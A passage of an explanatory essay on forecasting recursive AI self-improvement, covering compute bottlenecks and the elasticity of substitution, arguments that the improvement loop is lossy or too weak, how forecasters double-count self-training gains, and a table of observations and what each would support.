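*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest but picks only the low-hanging fruit. An experiment with NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible, followed this pattern. Agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors spent about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. A better agent may find harder improvements, so the result describes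 one generation of agents, not a permanent limit.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The core loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could speed up its own development on checkable problems while improving much more slowly at messy work. Forecasters should not assume that faster progress in coding and mathematics means equally fast progress in everything else.

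Revenue can also form a loop, in which better models bring in more money, which pays for more chips for training better models. This loop could speed up progress even if no AI system improved a training procedure, so acceleration alone is not evidence of recursive self-improvement.

### Compute as a bottleneck

The growth model above assumes that additional AI researchers can always do useful work. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, and software cannot create chips. Whether this stops an acceleration depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, thinking and compute have to grow together.

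Forethought's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes an objection from Epoch AI based on American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and machinery is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, and labour and compute initially mattered equally, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers could raise effective research effort only about fivefold. Epoch AI says it knows of no good estimate of σ for AI research itself.

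One reply is that such formulas give absurd results when extrapolated far. The same reasoning, applied when the only computer was an abacus, would have implied that modern chips could make AI research only a few times faster. This is a good reason not to treat the fivefold limit as exact, but it doesn't show that σ is above 1 today.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, for AI companies. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they examined how research compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. Their first estimate was 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes. Their second was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable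 from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions make different assumptions about what researchers need. The first measures raw compute, which became much cheaper relative to staff. Companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if one could replace the other. The second measures the number of experiments close in size to the leading models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, which suggests they could not do without these experiments.

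The data are not enough to tell which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong.

Companies can also learn from small experiments if the results carry over to large models. They could stop enlarging their best model for a while, which would let them run more experiments at full scale as training became more efficient. Whitfill has raised the possibility that σ starts above 1 and falls as AI labour becomes abundant, in which case progress would accelerate for a time and then fizzle out.

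The growth model can also cover the middle case, where σ is exactly 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses an estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input. AI researchers then contribute only the other third, so λ is divided by three. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the second and third doublings would take 14.8 and 18.2 months instead of 11.2 and 10.4, so progress would no longer accelerate.

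Compute may limit training as well as research. Cunningham and colleagues describe evidence that many past improvements in algorithms helped mainly in larger training runs. If that continues, better algorithms will help less once training runs stop growing. But companies were looking for methods that worked at large scale because they could afford large training runs. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for different methods.

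### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, expects AI to become central to AI development without causing a takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he says that a takeoff requires models to keep producing better models, each generation to bring larger improvements than the last, and the loop to run without losing efficiency. He thinks friction will undermine all three conditions, and that adding more agents and compute will lead to more repetition and waste.

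The first source of friction is that agents do best with a single score, as in Karpathy's autoresearch, while the best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at other tasks. The agents in PostTrainBench and A-Evolve-Training fit this description fairly well, since they quickly improved the scores they were working on but rarely found a new direction without help.

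This is a good argument against assuming that every gain carries over in full. It doesn't show how much is lost, and a loop can lose a lot and still accelerate. If each doubling of software would triple research productivity with no losses, productivity would still double even if a third of the gain were lost.

Lambert also predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, but whether it does will depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The Epoch Capabilities Index can also be read either way. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the index, so a steady rise in points is exponential growth in their model.

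### A loop five to ten times too weak

In September, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving extremely fast by the standards of other technologies, but only with exponentially growing resources. He also warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that he may be doing the same.

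His chart of the loop's strength draws on Cunningham and colleagues' model. With their other values unchanged, a loop this weak would raise research productivity by only 1.5% to 3% per index point, compared with the 9% they calculated from the survey. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far to discount what staff say about their own productivity.

Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration. The most serious challenge to this part of his case is METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but both findings can be right. Over 16 index points, even Naam's weak loop would make research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, and METR's tentative figures imply that AI had raised Anthropic's pace by a factor of about 1.6. The comparison is rough because pace and research productivity are different quantities, but it shows that AI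 can noticeably speed up research long before the process can sustain itself.

Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is undecided. He doubts the dispute matters much in practice, because he expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most areas even without an explosion. That may be true for someone interested in 2040, but the dispute matters more to a company or government deciding how much time it has to prepare.

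### Counting the same gain twice

Researchers usually estimate progress in AI software indirectly, as the improvement in models that extra training compute does not explain. This remainder includes everything else that makes models better, such as reinforcement learning on a model's own answers and self-made practice problems. A historical trend that covers all stages of training therefore already includes the gains from self-training.

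Suppose software efficiency triples every year, and self-training is responsible for a third of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Over three years, efficiency improves 27-fold, which already includes a factor of three from self-training. A forecaster who reads about new self-play results and multiplies the trend by self-training's contribution would count that factor twice and predict an 81-fold improvement.

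Forecasters can also leave self-training out by mistake. Some estimates, including the threefold one that Cunningham and colleagues use, cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. A forecaster using such an estimate should add the gains from later training once. New self-training methods justify a higher forecast only if they are improving faster than the methods behind the existing trend.

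AI's help with research can cause the same error. Suppose a capability index rises by 19 points a year and would rise by 11.8 without AI, so AI research acceleration is a factor of about 1.6. If better models raise this factor to 2, the index will rise by 11.8 × 2 = 23.6 points a year. Multiplying the current rate by 2 gives 38, which is too high because the 19 points already include the help that AI provides today.

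If self-training makes an AI model a better researcher, it also raises R in the growth model when the AI works on its successor. This effect is additional, so including it does not count the same gain twice.

Forecasts of automation should separate the effects of self-training from those of automating research. One of the best-known models is the AI Futures model. Kwa has built a simpler version with eight parameters, which, according to METR's summary, predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. In such a model, the starting rate of software progress should include the effect of past self-training, and automation should change that rate only through its effect on research.

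### What different observations would support

Some observations are good evidence for one loop, while others fit several explanations:

| Observation | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A system goes from beginner to superhuman in days under a fixed procedure | Fast self-training | How soon anyone will find a better procedure |
| Gains shrink over repeated rounds of the same training | Self-training near its plateau | Whether a new procedure would restart progress |
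| An AI-designed kernel or training method shortens the next model's training | AI contributing to the improvement procedure | Whether the next model is better at finding improvements |
| A new model finds larger improvements than the old one from the same start and budget | Recursion, for the kind of work tested | Whether the advantage will grow in later generations |
| Progress speeds up while spending on staff and chips also grows quickly | Any of the loops, or simply more investment | How fast progress would be with constant inputs |
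| Coding and mathematics speed up but less checkable work does not | Better self-training, or narrow recursion | Whether the gains will spread |
| Progress speeds up and then slows when the supply of chips stops growing | A compute bottleneck | Whether AI can find methods that need fewer experiments |
| Progress keeps speeding up over several generations with constant staff and chips | Self-sustaining acceleration | How long it can last |
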